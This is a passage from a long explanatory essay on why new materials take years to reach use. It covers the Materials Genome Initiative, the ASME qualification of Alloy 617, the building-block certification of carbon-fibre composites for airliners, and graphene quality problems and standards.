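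The US government adopted the claim when it launched the Materials Genome Initiative. The initiative's founding paper, the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), gives "about 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use" and sets a goal of cutting this by more than half. Its one worked example is the lithium-ion battery, which took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s. But Sony began selling these batteries in 1991, so the time to first use was about 15 years. *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, counts from a NASA battery of 1965 to the mid-2000s, a span of 40 years.

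The range has hardly changed since. White (2012) repeated the figure of 10 to 20 years in *The Materials Genome Initiative*. *Materials informatics across the product lifecycle* (2016) gave "20 years or more", and Vaia, Iannacchione and Rollett (2025) gave 15 to 20 years or more in *Revolutionizing Materials Science and Technology to Secure Our Future*.

Nobody can tell whether the Initiative has halved the time without knowing how long materials took before it. *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges this problem and reports that no consistent method of measurement existed. It proposes measuring from when somebody sets out to find a material for a given use to when a commercial product first uses it. The agency's partners tried this on only two materials, a high-strength steel and a phone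 glass. The method suits projects that begin with a definite goal, but it leaves out any years between a discovery and somebody thinking of a use for it.

### Materials that took only a few years

King looked for materials that had reached the market faster. He had directed the Critical Materials Institute, a US government research centre that helped develop some of them, including the aluminium–cerium alloys in the table.

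| Material | Clock | Years | What manufacturers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin–silver–copper solder | Invention in 1994 to worldwide standard in 2006 | 12 | A solder without lead |
| Aluminium–cerium casting alloys | Conception in 2014 to first commercial use | About 3 | Castings that need no heat treatment, which can distort them |
| Neodymium–iron–boron magnets | Discovery in 1984 to commercial production in 1986 | 2 | A replacement for samarium–cobalt magnets |
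| Aluminium alloy in the iPhone 6S | Sale of the easily bent iPhone 6 in 2014 to sale of its successor in 2015 | About 1 | A stiffer phone body |

Some of these times are underestimates. Researchers had been looking for a magnet without cobalt since the 1970s, several years before the 1984 papers that King uses as his starting point. He also says he does not know when Apple began work on its alloy. The solder took 12 years, which is within the usual range, but that was the time to become a worldwide standard, not just to reach first use. Still, the cases show that some materials can go into production within a few years of discovery.

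In all four cases, manufacturers already had a product that needed the material. Eagar's materials mostly offered new abilities that no existing product could use, so they went unused until somebody invented one that could. Regulation created the demand for the solder. The European Union banned lead in most new electronics from July 2006, and Japan introduced rules against it, so manufacturers had to switch whether or not the new solder was better.

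It also helps if a material works with existing equipment. The new solder melts at about 217 °C, about 34 degrees higher than the old one, so factories had to adjust their processes. Electronics companies redesign their products often and could make these changes in the next generation. Makers of fluorescent lamps had a shrinking market and little reason to change their factories, so researchers at King's institute needed a new red phosphor that the factories could use without changes. The researchers had planned to make and test 12 families of materials, but a lamp manufacturer ruled out nine of them after a short review, which cut the planned experiments by 75 per cent.

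Without a customer like this, adoption of a new material can stall. *Setting the Scene* describes two dilemmas. Buyers want a lower price before they adopt a material, but the price will not fall until they buy it in quantity. Designers want evidence of how it performs in service, which nobody can collect until a designer uses it. Meanwhile, competing materials improve. Eagar's *The Quiet Revolution in Materials Manufacturing and Production* (1998) reported that the cost of structural steel had halved in a decade, and that new-materials businesses had grown much less than people had forecast in the 1980s.

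The consequences of failure were also fairly small in King's cases. A phone maker can replace a phone whose body bends, and it can choose the alloy without outside approval, while the designers of a nuclear reactor have much less freedom.

### Alloy 617

Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, was already on sale for other uses when US researchers began trying to qualify it for reactors. Ordinary nuclear plants run at about 290 °C, but some proposed designs would run at more than twice that. ASME's boiler code allowed only five materials for the hot parts of such reactors, and none could be used above about 750 °C. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Cases and Technical Bases*, a US programme had been testing Alloy 617 since 2005, mainly for heat exchangers. The laboratory's *Updated Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel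 Code Case* explains that the programme preferred it to other nickel alloys mainly because it was technically mature, which gave the project a head start.

The longest tests measured creep. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020) reports that ASME accepts extrapolation to three times the length of the test, which Kimura considers reliable. Approval for 100,000 hours of service therefore required about 33,000 hours of data, or 3.75 years, and the researchers had to test several batches of the alloy.

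The researchers also needed data on fatigue, the damage from repeated loading. Every time a reactor shuts down and restarts, its parts cool and heat up again, which strains the metal. ASME's rules for hot reactor parts combine this damage with creep:

Σ(n/N) + Σ(t/T) ≤ D

Here n is the number of cycles a part will go through, and N is the number it could safely withstand if there were no creep. The time it will spend under a given stress and temperature is t, and T is the time it could safely spend under those conditions if there were no fatigue. Suppose a part goes through 1,000 cycles out of an allowed 10,000, and spends 30,000 hours under load out of an allowed 100,000. The sum is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The limit, D, is less than 1 when both kinds of damage occur, because each can make the other worse.

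Researchers have to find this limit for each alloy by repeatedly straining specimens and holding the strain during each cycle. A test of a thousand cycles with one-hour holds takes six weeks, but real parts may spend months at operating temperature between shutdowns.

The researchers then submitted the data and their proposed design values to ASME's committees. A working group, a subgroup and the full committee each had to agree. The members are volunteers from industry, national laboratories and elsewhere, and they meet four times a year. Balloting took three years and ended in autumn 2019, when ASME allowed designers to use the alloy at up to about 950 °C. ASME had already approved a version of the rules for use at up to 425 °C.

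The project took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million. Idaho National Laboratory puts the full cost, including earlier work and outside contributions, at tens of millions of dollars over decades. Balloting took a quarter of the 12 years, and the minimum creep test took a little under a third. The remaining time included other tests, analysis and drafting. A larger budget might have shortened that work, since $15 million over 12 years is only $1.25 million a year.

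The committees might also approve the next alloy faster. Richard Wright, who managed the project, said part of the delay came from reviving an approval process that ASME had not used for a new high-temperature material since the 1990s.

ASME is a professional society, so the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still had to decide whether to accept the alloy. Its staff reviewed both sets of rules separately. ASME's approval covers only 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, while a new reactor may be designed to last 60 years. The reactor's owner would have to replace the Alloy 617 parts several times or wait for researchers to collect longer creep data.

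### From grams to tonnes

A laboratory may make less than a gram of a new material a day, while a factory may need to make more than a tonne. Works in Progress points out that a laboratory can report success if a small fraction of its samples have an impressive property, but a factory needs nearly all of its output to have it. Some properties also get worse as the amount of material grows.

Carbon nanotubes are extremely strong for their weight, but they tangle and pick up defects as they get longer, and researchers struggle to make them longer than a few centimetres. If a fibre has one serious flaw every ten metres on average, a one-centimetre specimen has a 99.9 per cent chance of having none, so it will nearly always appear strong in laboratory tests. A cable made from a hundred-metre length of the fibre will have about ten flaws and will break at the worst one.

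Large ingots cool slowly, which changes their grains and can also let alloying elements separate. The time the middle of a casting takes to cool grows with the square of the casting's thickness, so one ten times as thick takes about a hundred times as long. Engineers can sometimes compensate by changing the composition or the heat treatment, but this makes a somewhat different material, and they must measure its properties again.

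Impurities also become harder to ignore as production grows. Some battery materials give off toxic by-products at a few parts per million. A chemist making a gram at a time would produce only a few millionths of a gram of by-product and might never notice it, but a factory making a tonne a day would have to deal with a few grams every day.

Companies usually try to find these problems in a pilot plant, which might make 100 kilograms per batch. This is enough for many of the tests that customers require, but usually too little to make the material cheaply. A full-sized factory may need different equipment, which can make the earlier tests invalid.

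The reason is that the design allowable depends on the spread of the test results as well as their average. In the earlier example, thirty specimens broke at an average of 500 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 20, which gave an allowable of about 464 for 90 per cent of the output. Suppose the maker moves to a larger furnace that heats the metal less evenly. The average stays at 500, but the standard deviation rises to 30 and the allowable falls to about 447. A part that relied on the old value is no longer safe by the designer's standard. The maker therefore has to test enough specimens from the new furnace to measure the spread.

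NIST's 2016 framework questions a diagram in the Materials Genome Initiative's founding paper that puts certification before manufacturing, because most certification requires a stable manufacturing process first. A company can start testing while it is still changing the process, but it may have to repeat the tests. The need to requalify can also discourage later improvements, because a cheaper process has to save enough to pay for the new tests.

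### What the Materials Genome Initiative has shortened

The Initiative has helped most with choosing what to make. *The Current State of Materials Research* (National Academies, 2023) describes CALPHAD as a critical part of alloy design in universities and industry. Engineers give CALPHAD software the free energy of each phase, meaning each crystal structure or liquid that the alloy might form. The software finds the combination of phases with the lowest total free energy at a given temperature and composition. If an alloy would form a brittle phase, engineers can reject it without casting it.

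CALPHAD does not predict the size and arrangement of the grains, which greatly affect strength. Other programs can simulate these, but according to the National Academies, connecting models of atoms, grains and whole parts is still difficult. The most popular method for simulating atoms also gives unreliable predictions of many electrical, optical and magnetic properties.

The best evidence of shorter development times comes from individual companies. NIST's *Data Driven* reports that General Electric used data and computer models to develop new jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple's watches were ready for the market in about two years. Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), who both helped to run the Initiative, say in *Accelerating Materials Innovation* that alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for coins took a fraction of the traditional time. The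 National Science and Technology Council claimed in 2021 only that the Initiative had accelerated deployment "in select applications".

Friedersdorf and Warren acknowledge that the greatest successes have been in fields with mature theory and software, such as metals, and that it helps to start close to a known material. Engineers can do less with polymers, which often lack good models, or with unfamiliar alloys, for which nobody has collected the necessary data. Friedersdorf and Warren call collecting such data the critical bottleneck, and they hope that automated laboratories will speed it up.

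Faster design leaves most of the later work still to be done. If design takes three years of a fifteen-year development, software that did it instantly would save only a fifth of the time. Vaia and colleagues similarly warn that speeding up individual research steps does not automatically bring a material into use sooner. They estimate that even a new material within a familiar class can take a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars to turn into a reliable, certified product. However, they are arguing for a new national programme, so they have a reason to emphasise the delay.

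It is also too early to judge the Initiative by the materials that companies have finished. Any material that researchers began in 2011 and is already in use has taken 15 years or less, while slower ones are still in development. So the finished materials will look fast even if the typical time has not changed.

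## Certifying carbon-fibre composites for airliners

Chemists made the first high-strength carbon fibres around 1960. The fibres reached their first regular use about ten years later, in golf clubs that went on sale in the early 1970s. They took about fifty years to form the wings and fuselage of an airliner, the Boeing 787, which is about half carbon-fibre composite by weight and first carried passengers in 2011.

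### From the first fibres to the 787

A carbon-fibre composite consists of thin carbon fibres in a plastic resin, usually epoxy. The fibres carry most of the load and the resin holds them in place. Roger Bacon of the American company Union Carbide grew very strong graphite whiskers in 1958, but only in tiny amounts. Akio Shindo, a Japanese government chemist, soon made carbon fibres by heating polyacrylonitrile, a common textile fibre. In the mid-1960s researchers at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment made such fibres much stronger by keeping them under tension during heating. The Japanese company Toray began commercial production in 1971.

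In the late 1960s, Rolls-Royce made an early attempt to use carbon fibre in a critical part, the fan blades of its RB211 jet engine. The blades broke up when engineers fired a dead bird at them, and the company switched to titanium. General Electric didn't put composite fan blades, which had titanium along their front edges, into airline service until 1995.

NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, began with parts that an airliner could lose safely. From 1973 airlines flew 108 composite spoilers on Boeing 737s. Spoilers are panels that rise from the top of a wing to reduce lift. The trials showed how the material aged in rain, sunlight and rough handling. After the 1973 oil crisis NASA paid for larger parts that would save fuel. *Flight service evaluation of an advanced composite empennage component* describes a composite fin that Lockheed designed for its L-1011 airliner. *Advanced Manufacturing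 Development of a Composite Empennage Component for L-1011 Aircraft* (Jackson and Dorward, 1982) reports on full-scale ground tests from 1979 to 1982, but the fin never entered airline service.

Boeing got further with a composite horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for the 737. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approved it in 1982, and airlines flew five sets from 1984. This showed that a company could win approval for a composite part whose failure might destroy the aircraft. Airbus then showed that a factory could make such parts for every aircraft on a production line, with a composite fin on the A310-300 in 1985 and a fully composite tail on the A320 in 1988. Boeing followed with the tail of the 777 in 1995. Ilcewicz and Cheng (2015), in *Development of AC 20-107B*, trace these structures to NASA's prototypes and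 to military aircraft of the 1970s and 1980s.

The 787 extended the use of carbon-fibre composites to the wings and the pressurised fuselage. AviTrader's *787 Dreamliner successfully completes fuselage barrel test* describes tests, begun in late 2007, on a section of the fuselage. Engineers applied the *limit load*, the highest load they expected in the aircraft's life, then the *ultimate load*, which is 150 per cent of the limit and the level required for certification, and finally a load above that. Boeing also broke a full-scale wing box, partly to check its calculations, according to The Engineer's *Wing leader*. Airbus followed with the A350, which is also about half composite and entered service in 2015.

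### Why composites need more tests than metals

An aluminium mill makes and tests a plate before an aircraft factory buys it. A composite factory makes much of the material as it makes the part, by stacking thin layers of resin-coated fibre, called plies, and curing the stack under heat and pressure. The part's final strength can vary greatly with this process, according to the FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009), so two factories could buy identical plies and produce parts of different strength.

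A ply is strong along its fibres and weak across them. Engineers therefore stack plies at several angles, and the strength of the laminate depends on how many lie in each direction. Feraboli explains in *Composite Materials Strength Determination Within the Current Certification Methodology for Aircraft Structures* that engineers can calculate a laminate's stiffness reliably, but no theory predicts when damage will begin across the full range of loads and shapes. In his example, designers may allow a strain of 1.36 per cent in one direction of a laminate and 1.02 per cent in another.

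A dropped tool can separate the plies inside a composite panel and leave only a faint dent. *Current State-of-the-Art in Composite Fixed-Wing Airframe Design, Analysis, and Certification* (Rousseau, 2013), a presentation by a Lockheed Martin engineer, contrasts this with metal, in which cracks grow gradually under repeated loads. Hidden damage can suddenly remove much of a composite's strength but barely shortens its fatigue life. The FAA therefore wants stronger evidence for damage that is harder to find. A part with damage that inspectors may never notice must still carry the ultimate load throughout the aircraft's life. If a scheduled inspection would find the damage, the part must carry more than the limit load until that inspection.

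Heat and moisture soften the resin, while cold makes it brittle. Feraboli describes tests at room temperature, at 71 °C on specimens saturated with water, and at −60 °C on dry ones. Engineers need to test under more than one condition because a joint may be weakest when hot and wet while another detail is weakest when cold. They can speed up ageing tests with heat, but the FAA warns against temperatures that change the resin's chemistry. Engineers who tested Grade 91 steel at too high a temperature faced a similar problem.

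In Feraboli's example of a single fitting, engineers test three temperature and moisture conditions, tension and compression, two thicknesses and three arrangements of plies. That makes 36 combinations, not counting tests with bolt holes.

### The building-block approach

Manufacturers deal with this through a series of tests known as the *building-block approach*, which starts with many small, cheap specimens and finishes with one or two complete structures. Feraboli gives the numbers for the 777 tail, and Rousseau gives typical numbers for a military aircraft.

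| Level | What engineers test | 777 tail | Lockheed Martin, typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons | Small, usually flat specimens | 8,059, including elements | About 6,000 |
| Elements | Joints, stiffeners and other simple features | Included above | About 4,000 |
| Subcomponents | Stiffened panels and sections of spar or rib | 305 | About 40 |
| Components | Complete parts, such as a rudder | Not listed separately | About 20 |
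| Full structure | Complete airframe or tail | Usually 2 | 2 |

Coupon tests measure the basic strength of the material and how much it varies. The 777 programme included 2,334 tests of laminate strength. Element tests add the features that concentrate stress, and bolted joints alone took 3,025 tests, or about 37 per cent of those at the two lowest levels. A manufacturer can reuse some of these results for a later aircraft with the same material and process and similar details.

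At the subcomponent level, engineers mainly check whether their calculations predict how a larger structure behaves. They then test one of the two full structures for strength and the other for its ability to survive repeated loading and damage. Two structures cannot be tested under every load condition. Lockheed Martin's computer model of one aircraft had 26,194 of them, according to Rousseau. Engineers calculate the stresses for every condition and use the tests to check the calculations. The industry calls this approach certification by analysis supported by test evidence.

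For a small part, a company can skip the lower levels of testing and test full-size parts until they break. Feraboli estimates that certifying his fitting this way would take 60 full-size fittings, compared with over 1,000 coupons if he started with the lower levels. But a fitting of a slightly different shape might need another 60, while the coupon data would still apply.

Fatigue tests take longest if engineers compensate for variation by running them for more lifetimes. Tomblin and Seneviratne, in *Durability & Damage Tolerance Testing and Analysis Protocols for Full-Scale Composite Airframe Structures*, calculate how many are necessary from a single structure:

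N = Γ(1 + 1/α) / (−ln p / 2.996)^(1/α)

Here p is the share of structures that must survive one lifetime, Γ is the gamma function, and 2.996 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. The parameter α is smaller when lifetimes vary more. With p at 0.90, a typical metal with an α of 4 needs 2.1 lifetimes of testing, while a composite with an α of 1.25 needs 13.6. If a test rig took a year to simulate one lifetime, testing such a composite airframe would take more than thirteen years.

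Engineers avoid most of this testing by raising the loads. Composites vary much less in strength than in fatigue life, so a modest increase in load can replace many lifetimes of testing. With the older data that many programmes use, engineers can test for one lifetime if they raise the loads by 17.7 per cent, or for two if they raise them by 12.7 per cent. Tomblin and Seneviratne's preliminary results for one newer material suggest that 9.5 per cent might be enough for one lifetime. However, the higher loads may damage metal parts in the same airframe more than normal service would, so those parts often need separate tests.

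*Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter of the US military's composites handbook, describes the method as a way to reduce technical and financial risk by making surprises less likely near the end of a programme. Late surprises still happen, as in 2009, when a test on a complete 787 airframe revealed damage where the wings join the fuselage. Boeing had to reinforce the joint, and the aircraft first flew about six months later than planned.

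### A-basis and B-basis allowables

Engineers use coupon results to calculate design allowables. They can be 95 per cent confident that 90 per cent of the output exceeds the *B-basis* allowable and that 99 per cent exceeds the stricter *A-basis* allowable. According to Feraboli, designers of composites nearly always use B-basis values, usually expressed as strains.

If strengths follow the normal curve, the allowable is

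x̄ − ks

where x̄ is the average of the test results and s is their standard deviation. If engineers knew the true average and spread, k would be 1.28 for B-basis and 2.33 for A-basis. With 30 specimens it is 1.78 and 3.06, because the specimens may happen to be stronger or more uniform than the rest of the output.

If 30 coupons break at an average of 800 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 64 (8 per cent), the B-basis allowable is about 686 megapascals and the A-basis about 604. Feraboli reports that strengths typically vary by 6 to 10 per cent when the fibres break first, but by 11 to 18 per cent when the resin fails first. With the same average but 15 per cent variation, the allowables would fall to about 587 and 432. Designers therefore prefer laminates with fibres in several directions, so that the fibres limit the strain on the resin.

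The calculation treats the 30 coupons as independent. If they come from five batches that differ from one another, engineers can infer less from them about the next batch and have to set a lower allowable. Engineers also reduce it for heat, moisture, bolt holes and damage. For example, if hot and wet conditions reduced the strength by 20 per cent and a hole reduced the remainder by 40 per cent, the 686 megapascals would fall to about 329, or 41 per cent of the original average.

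### What the FAA asks for

The first version of the FAA's guidance, *Composite Aircraft Structure* (1978), was five pages long, plus an appendix. It called for manufacturers to measure the effects of moisture and temperature, and to show that composite structures were at least as safe against fatigue as metal ones. It also suggested that they periodically inspect and test parts that had spent a long time in service, since nobody yet had decades of experience with the material.

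The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (1984) added guidance on impact damage and the extra variability of composites. The 2009 version (AC 20-107B) grew to 37 pages. It sorts damage into five categories, covers glued joints in much more detail, and explains when a change of material or process requires new tests. The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2010) is the same circular with minor changes to wording and format, and appears to be the latest revision. Europe's regulator issued matching guidance in July 2010. Representatives of Airbus and Boeing signed the Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group's *Recommendation Report to FAA* (2018), which was revised in June 2024. Both versions of the report are proposals from an advisory group and do not replace the circular.

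All versions of the guidance are advisory. They describe "an acceptable means" of meeting the FAA's rules, and a manufacturer can propose another. The rules are binding, so a company that ignores the guidance must still prove that its structure is strong enough. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* describes a similar arrangement for small aircraft, in which the FAA accepts industry standards as one way to comply.

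Ilcewicz and Cheng, who both worked for the FAA, argue that the general wording of the 1984 guidance had not held back new technology, and that neither accidents nor industry groups had forced the agency to revise it. They had a reason to defend their agency, but the development of the 787 supports their argument. Boeing designed the plane and broke its first large test sections while the 1984 version was still in force. The FAA did add special conditions for the 787, including one on whether its fuselage would protect passengers in a crash as well as a metal one would.

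### What the tests cost, and who can share them

In 2015, Lockheed Martin engineer D. Scott Norwood presented a comparison of what each level of testing had cost across several years of the company's past programmes. Coupon tests took the most time but cost the least, while tests of complete airframes cost the most but were fairly quick, according to CompositesWorld's *Aerocomposite material certification*. Rousseau similarly wrote that qualifying a material costs little compared with large certification tests.

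Norwood also found that companies test composites more than metals mainly because they already have test data for metals. Part of the extra testing is therefore due to composites being new, and should decrease as data on them accumulate.

Shared databases of material properties can speed up certification. CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 1* describes AGATE, a database from the 1990s, and NCAMP, a newer one focused on aerospace. A company that chooses a listed material can skip many of the tests it would otherwise need to compare candidates. It must still test samples from its own factory to show that it can reproduce the listed properties, because the FAA generally approves materials only as part of a particular aircraft. If a full data set takes 30 specimens for each property and this check takes eight, the company needs nearly three-quarters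 fewer specimens.

The saving for a whole aircraft is smaller. Tests of single plies and of laminate strength made up 32 per cent of the coupon and element tests on the 777 tail. Even if Boeing had found those results in a database, it would have had to run the other two-thirds of the tests, including those of bolted joints. Large manufacturers also have years of data on their own materials and little reason to switch to shared ones. In 2013 Rousseau still listed persuading them to do so among his ideas for the future.

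### Replacing tests with analysis

Better calculations could reduce the kinds of testing that a database cannot reduce. Norwood thought in 2015 that computer methods could make testing more focused, chiefly at the levels between coupons and complete airframes, but were not ready to replace it. He still considered coupon tests necessary. Rousseau pointed out that a detailed model of how a part fails needs its own tests, so it starts to save money only the second time it is used, and many features are never reused.

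Progress since then has been gradual. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* reported that DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre, thinks replacing some tests with virtual assessments may help technologies mature faster.

The most detailed plan concerns 3D-printed metal, which resembles composites because the factory makes the material and the part together. 3D Printing Industry's *Can Computer Simulations Make Metal AM Certification in Aviation Faster* describes a 195-page strategy from NASA and the FAA. Establishing allowables for one metal and one printing process costs more than $1 million and takes at least 18 months, and a new machine or part shape can require starting again. The strategy would grade simulations by how well developers have checked them against experiments. Some programs that predict the stresses left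 by printing are already good enough for industrial use, but those that predict fatigue life from basic physics need much more work.

### How much of the fifty years was certification

The programmes for the 737 stabiliser (1977 to 1982), the 777 (1990 to 1995) and the 787 (2004 to 2011) lasted about 17 years in total. If certification had taken all of that time, it would account for about a third of the half-century, but the companies also spent those years on design, tools and factories, and a metal airliner needs certification too. However, the total leaves out the years companies spent on allowables before a programme started, and any composite aircraft they never attempted because of the expected cost of testing.

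Price was a large obstacle at first. Carbon fibre cost hundreds of dollars a kilogram around 1970 and a few tens of dollars by the 1990s. An airline recovers the extra cost of a lighter aircraft through lower fuel bills, so the case for composites weakened when oil prices collapsed in 1986 and strengthened again in the 2000s. Manufacture was also slow because workers laid many early parts by hand. Rousseau wrote that even in 2013, metal was cheaper and faster for complicated internal parts, and easier to modify after engineers had released the drawings.

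Rousseau also describes managers as cautious. The airframe is often one of the cheaper parts of an aircraft programme, so they see little reason to take risks with it, and they tend to return to proven technology as their cost estimates become firmer. They also have few chances to reconsider, because most of the weight saving is available only in a new aircraft design. Boeing's new airliners entered service in 1982 and 1983, 1995 and 2011, so a material that was not ready for one of them could wait more than a decade for the next. Certification made this worse. Feraboli reports that a new set of allowables usually takes several years and that its cost ties manufacturers to the materials they already know.

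Military aircraft offer a rough comparison, because they do not need FAA certification. Their makers adopted composites earlier, in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that civil rules or airlines' greater concern with cost slowed adoption in airliners. But the share of composites in fighters then levelled off at around 30 per cent, well below the 787's, which Rousseau attributes largely to the shapes and loads of fighter parts. Lockheed Martin breaks about 10,000 coupons and elements for a typical military aircraft, more than Boeing did for the 777 tail. This suggests that the FAA's rules alone did not create the need for thousands of tests, though it does not show what a company would do without any regulator, because military customers have their own safety requirements.

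## Graphene from its isolation in 2004 to commercial products

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, arranged in a honeycomb pattern. Graphite, the material in pencils, is a stack of such sheets. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov of the University of Manchester isolated graphene in 2004 and won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. By 2013, about nine years after its isolation, the sports company Head was selling tennis rackets that contained graphene. Carbon fibre took a similar time, about ten years, to reach golf clubs. The electronics and batteries that people expected from graphene have taken far longer, mostly because it was hard to make well and few customers needed it. Regulators caused only a small part of the delay.

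### One name for several materials

Geim and Novoselov pressed sticky tape onto graphite and peeled off layers until some flakes were only a few atoms thick. Mortimer's *Graphene* dates the breakthrough to their October 2004 paper on how an electric field affects such thin films. Geim and Novoselov put flakes on a silicon wafer, attached electrodes, and showed that a voltage could change how well the carbon conducted. The thinnest flakes were only about ten micrometres across, and the researchers had to find each one under a microscope.

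Companies that make graphene powder usually start with graphite and break it apart in a liquid, often with ultrasound. *High yield production of graphene by liquid phase exfoliation of graphite* (2008) described such a method and called it scalable. The researchers dried the product into films made up mostly of stacks of fewer than five layers. Leftover solvent made up about 10 per cent of the films' weight.

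Another method is to oxidise the graphite, which pushes its layers apart. This yields large quantities of graphene oxide, but the oxide is full of defects and does not conduct electricity, according to *High-yield scalable graphene nanosheet production from compressed graphite using electrochemical exfoliation*. Makers can remove much, but not all, of the oxygen afterwards.

Electronics companies need a continuous film. Manufacturers usually grow one by passing a gas such as methane over hot copper, where carbon atoms settle into a sheet. They then have to move the sheet onto a chip or screen, and the transfer can tear, wrinkle or contaminate it.

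Manufacturers can make far more graphene by weight as powder than as film. *Opportunities for nanomaterials in more sustainable aviation* reports that in 2018 China could make 2,000 tonnes of graphene powder and 3.5 million square metres of film a year. James McKenzie wrote in Physics World that a square metre of graphene weighs 0.77 milligrams. At that weight, a year's film would total less than three kilograms if it was all one layer thick.

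Graphene powder and graphene wafers also differ in price. Physics World's *The value of sorting graphene flakes from fakes* gave a price of $7,950 in 2018 for a four-inch wafer from a service that makes custom circuits. The graphene on such a wafer weighs about six millionths of a gram. Making powder cheaper therefore does little to help a company that wants to build graphene chips.

### What suppliers sold as graphene

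In 2018 Kauling and colleagues tested graphene flakes from more than 60 suppliers in the Americas, Asia and Europe. They counted stacks of up to ten layers as graphene, because thicker ones behave much like graphite. *Researchers offer solution in fight against fake graphene* (2018), a release from the National University of Singapore, reports that most samples contained less than 10 per cent graphene and only one contained more than 40 per cent high-quality graphene. Gizmodo's *Most Commercial Graphene Is Just Expensive Pencil Lead, New Study Finds* reports instead that samples from a third of the companies contained less than 10 per cent graphene and none contained more than 50 per cent. In both accounts, the products were mainly graphite.

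Such percentages depend on whether researchers count the flakes or weigh them. Suppose all the flakes in a powder have the same area, but half have 5 layers and half have 100. The powder is 50 per cent graphene by number but less than 5 per cent by weight, and customers generally pay by weight.

Later tests found similar problems. Parker, Leich and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of Commercial Graphenes*, examined five products from companies that claimed to supply tonnes a year, and found a substantial amount of graphite-like material in all five. *Benchmarking of graphene-based materials* found that products with few defects had a surface area below 200 square metres per gram. A single layer has two faces, so McKenzie's weight implies about 2,600 square metres per gram. A stack of N layers exposes only its two outer faces, which gives

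surface area ≈ 2,600/N square metres per gram

A surface area of 200 square metres per gram corresponds to about 13 layers, which is too thick to count as graphene. The individual flakes may be thinner than this, because flakes that stick together in the powder hide some of their surface. The products with thinner flakes had more defects, so makers were still choosing between thin flakes and few defects.

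For *Graphene oxide classification and standardization* (2023), Donato, Tan and colleagues bought 34 products from 25 companies, at prices from $0.40 to $2,300 a gram. The analysts did not know which product they were testing, and two were decoys that the sellers had not labelled as graphene oxide. Only two of the 34 met the researchers' strictest limits for thickness and width. Eight contained more than 1 per cent metal residue by weight, and one liquid had a fifth of the concentration stated on its label. Two supposed graphene oxides looked the same as the decoys until the analysts used Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a material by how it scatters laser light.

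### How bad samples slow a good material

An engineer who adds a powder sold as graphene to a plastic and sees no improvement cannot tell whether graphene doesn't help or the powder was actually graphite. The company may then abandon a use that would have worked with real graphene. Contamination can also make tests of real graphene misleading. The American Ceramic Society describes experiments in which graphene contaminated with silicon performed up to 50 per cent worse in electrodes than clean graphene.

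Bad suppliers can also drive out good ones, as the economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 about used cars. Suppose real graphene is worth $100 a kilogram to a buyer, graphite sold as graphene is worth $10, and a third of suppliers sell the real thing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay no more than the average value, $40 a kilogram. If real graphene costs $60 a kilogram to make, its makers lose money and leave the market, and the average quality falls. Buyers can prevent this by testing what they buy, but a small plastics company is unlikely to own the necessary equipment, such as an electron microscope.

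Some people defend the use of low-grade material. Chemistry World's *An independent view on the graphene war* accepts that some suppliers passed off graphite as graphene, but argues that the industry would stagnate without multi-layered material. *Evolving Strategies for Producing Multiscale Graphene‐Enhanced Fiber‐Reinforced Polymer Composites* notes that many uses do not require the best quality. A thick flake may be adequate in a plastic car part, but the manufacturer still needs to know how thick it is and whether the next delivery will be the same.

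### The standards that followed

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Nanotechnologies — Vocabulary* in 2017, 13 years after the Manchester paper. It gave companies agreed definitions, but they also needed an agreed way to test a sample, which ISO published in 2021 as *Nanotechnologies — Structural characterization of graphene*. Analysts first use Raman spectroscopy to check whether a sample contains graphene or graphite. They then spread flakes on a surface, measure their width and thickness under microscopes, and calculate what share of the flakes, by number, have one layer or a few.

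ISO's *Nanotechnologies — Classification framework for graphene-related 2D materials* (2025) provides a template for data sheets so buyers can compare products from different suppliers. It treats graphene sheets and particles separately. ISO's *Nanotechnologies — Chemical characterization of graphene-related two-dimensional materials from powders and liquid dispersions* (2025) covers composition and metal impurities. Standards for films have been slower. ISO approved work on a test method for graphene sheets in October 2021, and as of June 2026 its website still listed the document as awaiting publication.

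These standards mostly explain how to measure and describe graphene, and do not set a minimum quality. A supplier can sell a powder that is 95 per cent graphite, provided the data sheet is accurate. ISO also lets users decide how often to test. The standards should make cheating easier to detect if customers insist on them.

### What companies sell by 2026

Most graphene goes into other materials as an additive. The Italian company Vittoria puts it in bicycle tyres, and paint makers add it to coatings that protect steel. In 2018 Ford began using it in foam parts under car bonnets. Graphene makes up less than half a per cent of the material in these parts, so a car maker's orders will not keep a large graphene factory busy. Builders in the English town of Amesbury poured a concrete floor containing graphene in 2021. Huawei uses graphene films to spread heat inside phones.

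Film-based electronics are at an earlier stage. Paragraf, a Cambridge University spin-out founded in 2017, grows graphene directly on the wafer, which avoids the difficult transfer from copper. According to McKenzie, its magnetic-field sensors work from extremely low temperatures up to 350 kelvins. By its own account, the company has raised over $150 million, and it opened its first graphene foundry at the end of 2025. *Moving graphene from lab to fab* (2024), by the journalist Anthony King, describes a prototype line at imec, a Belgian research institute, for graphene electronics, light-based devices and sensors.

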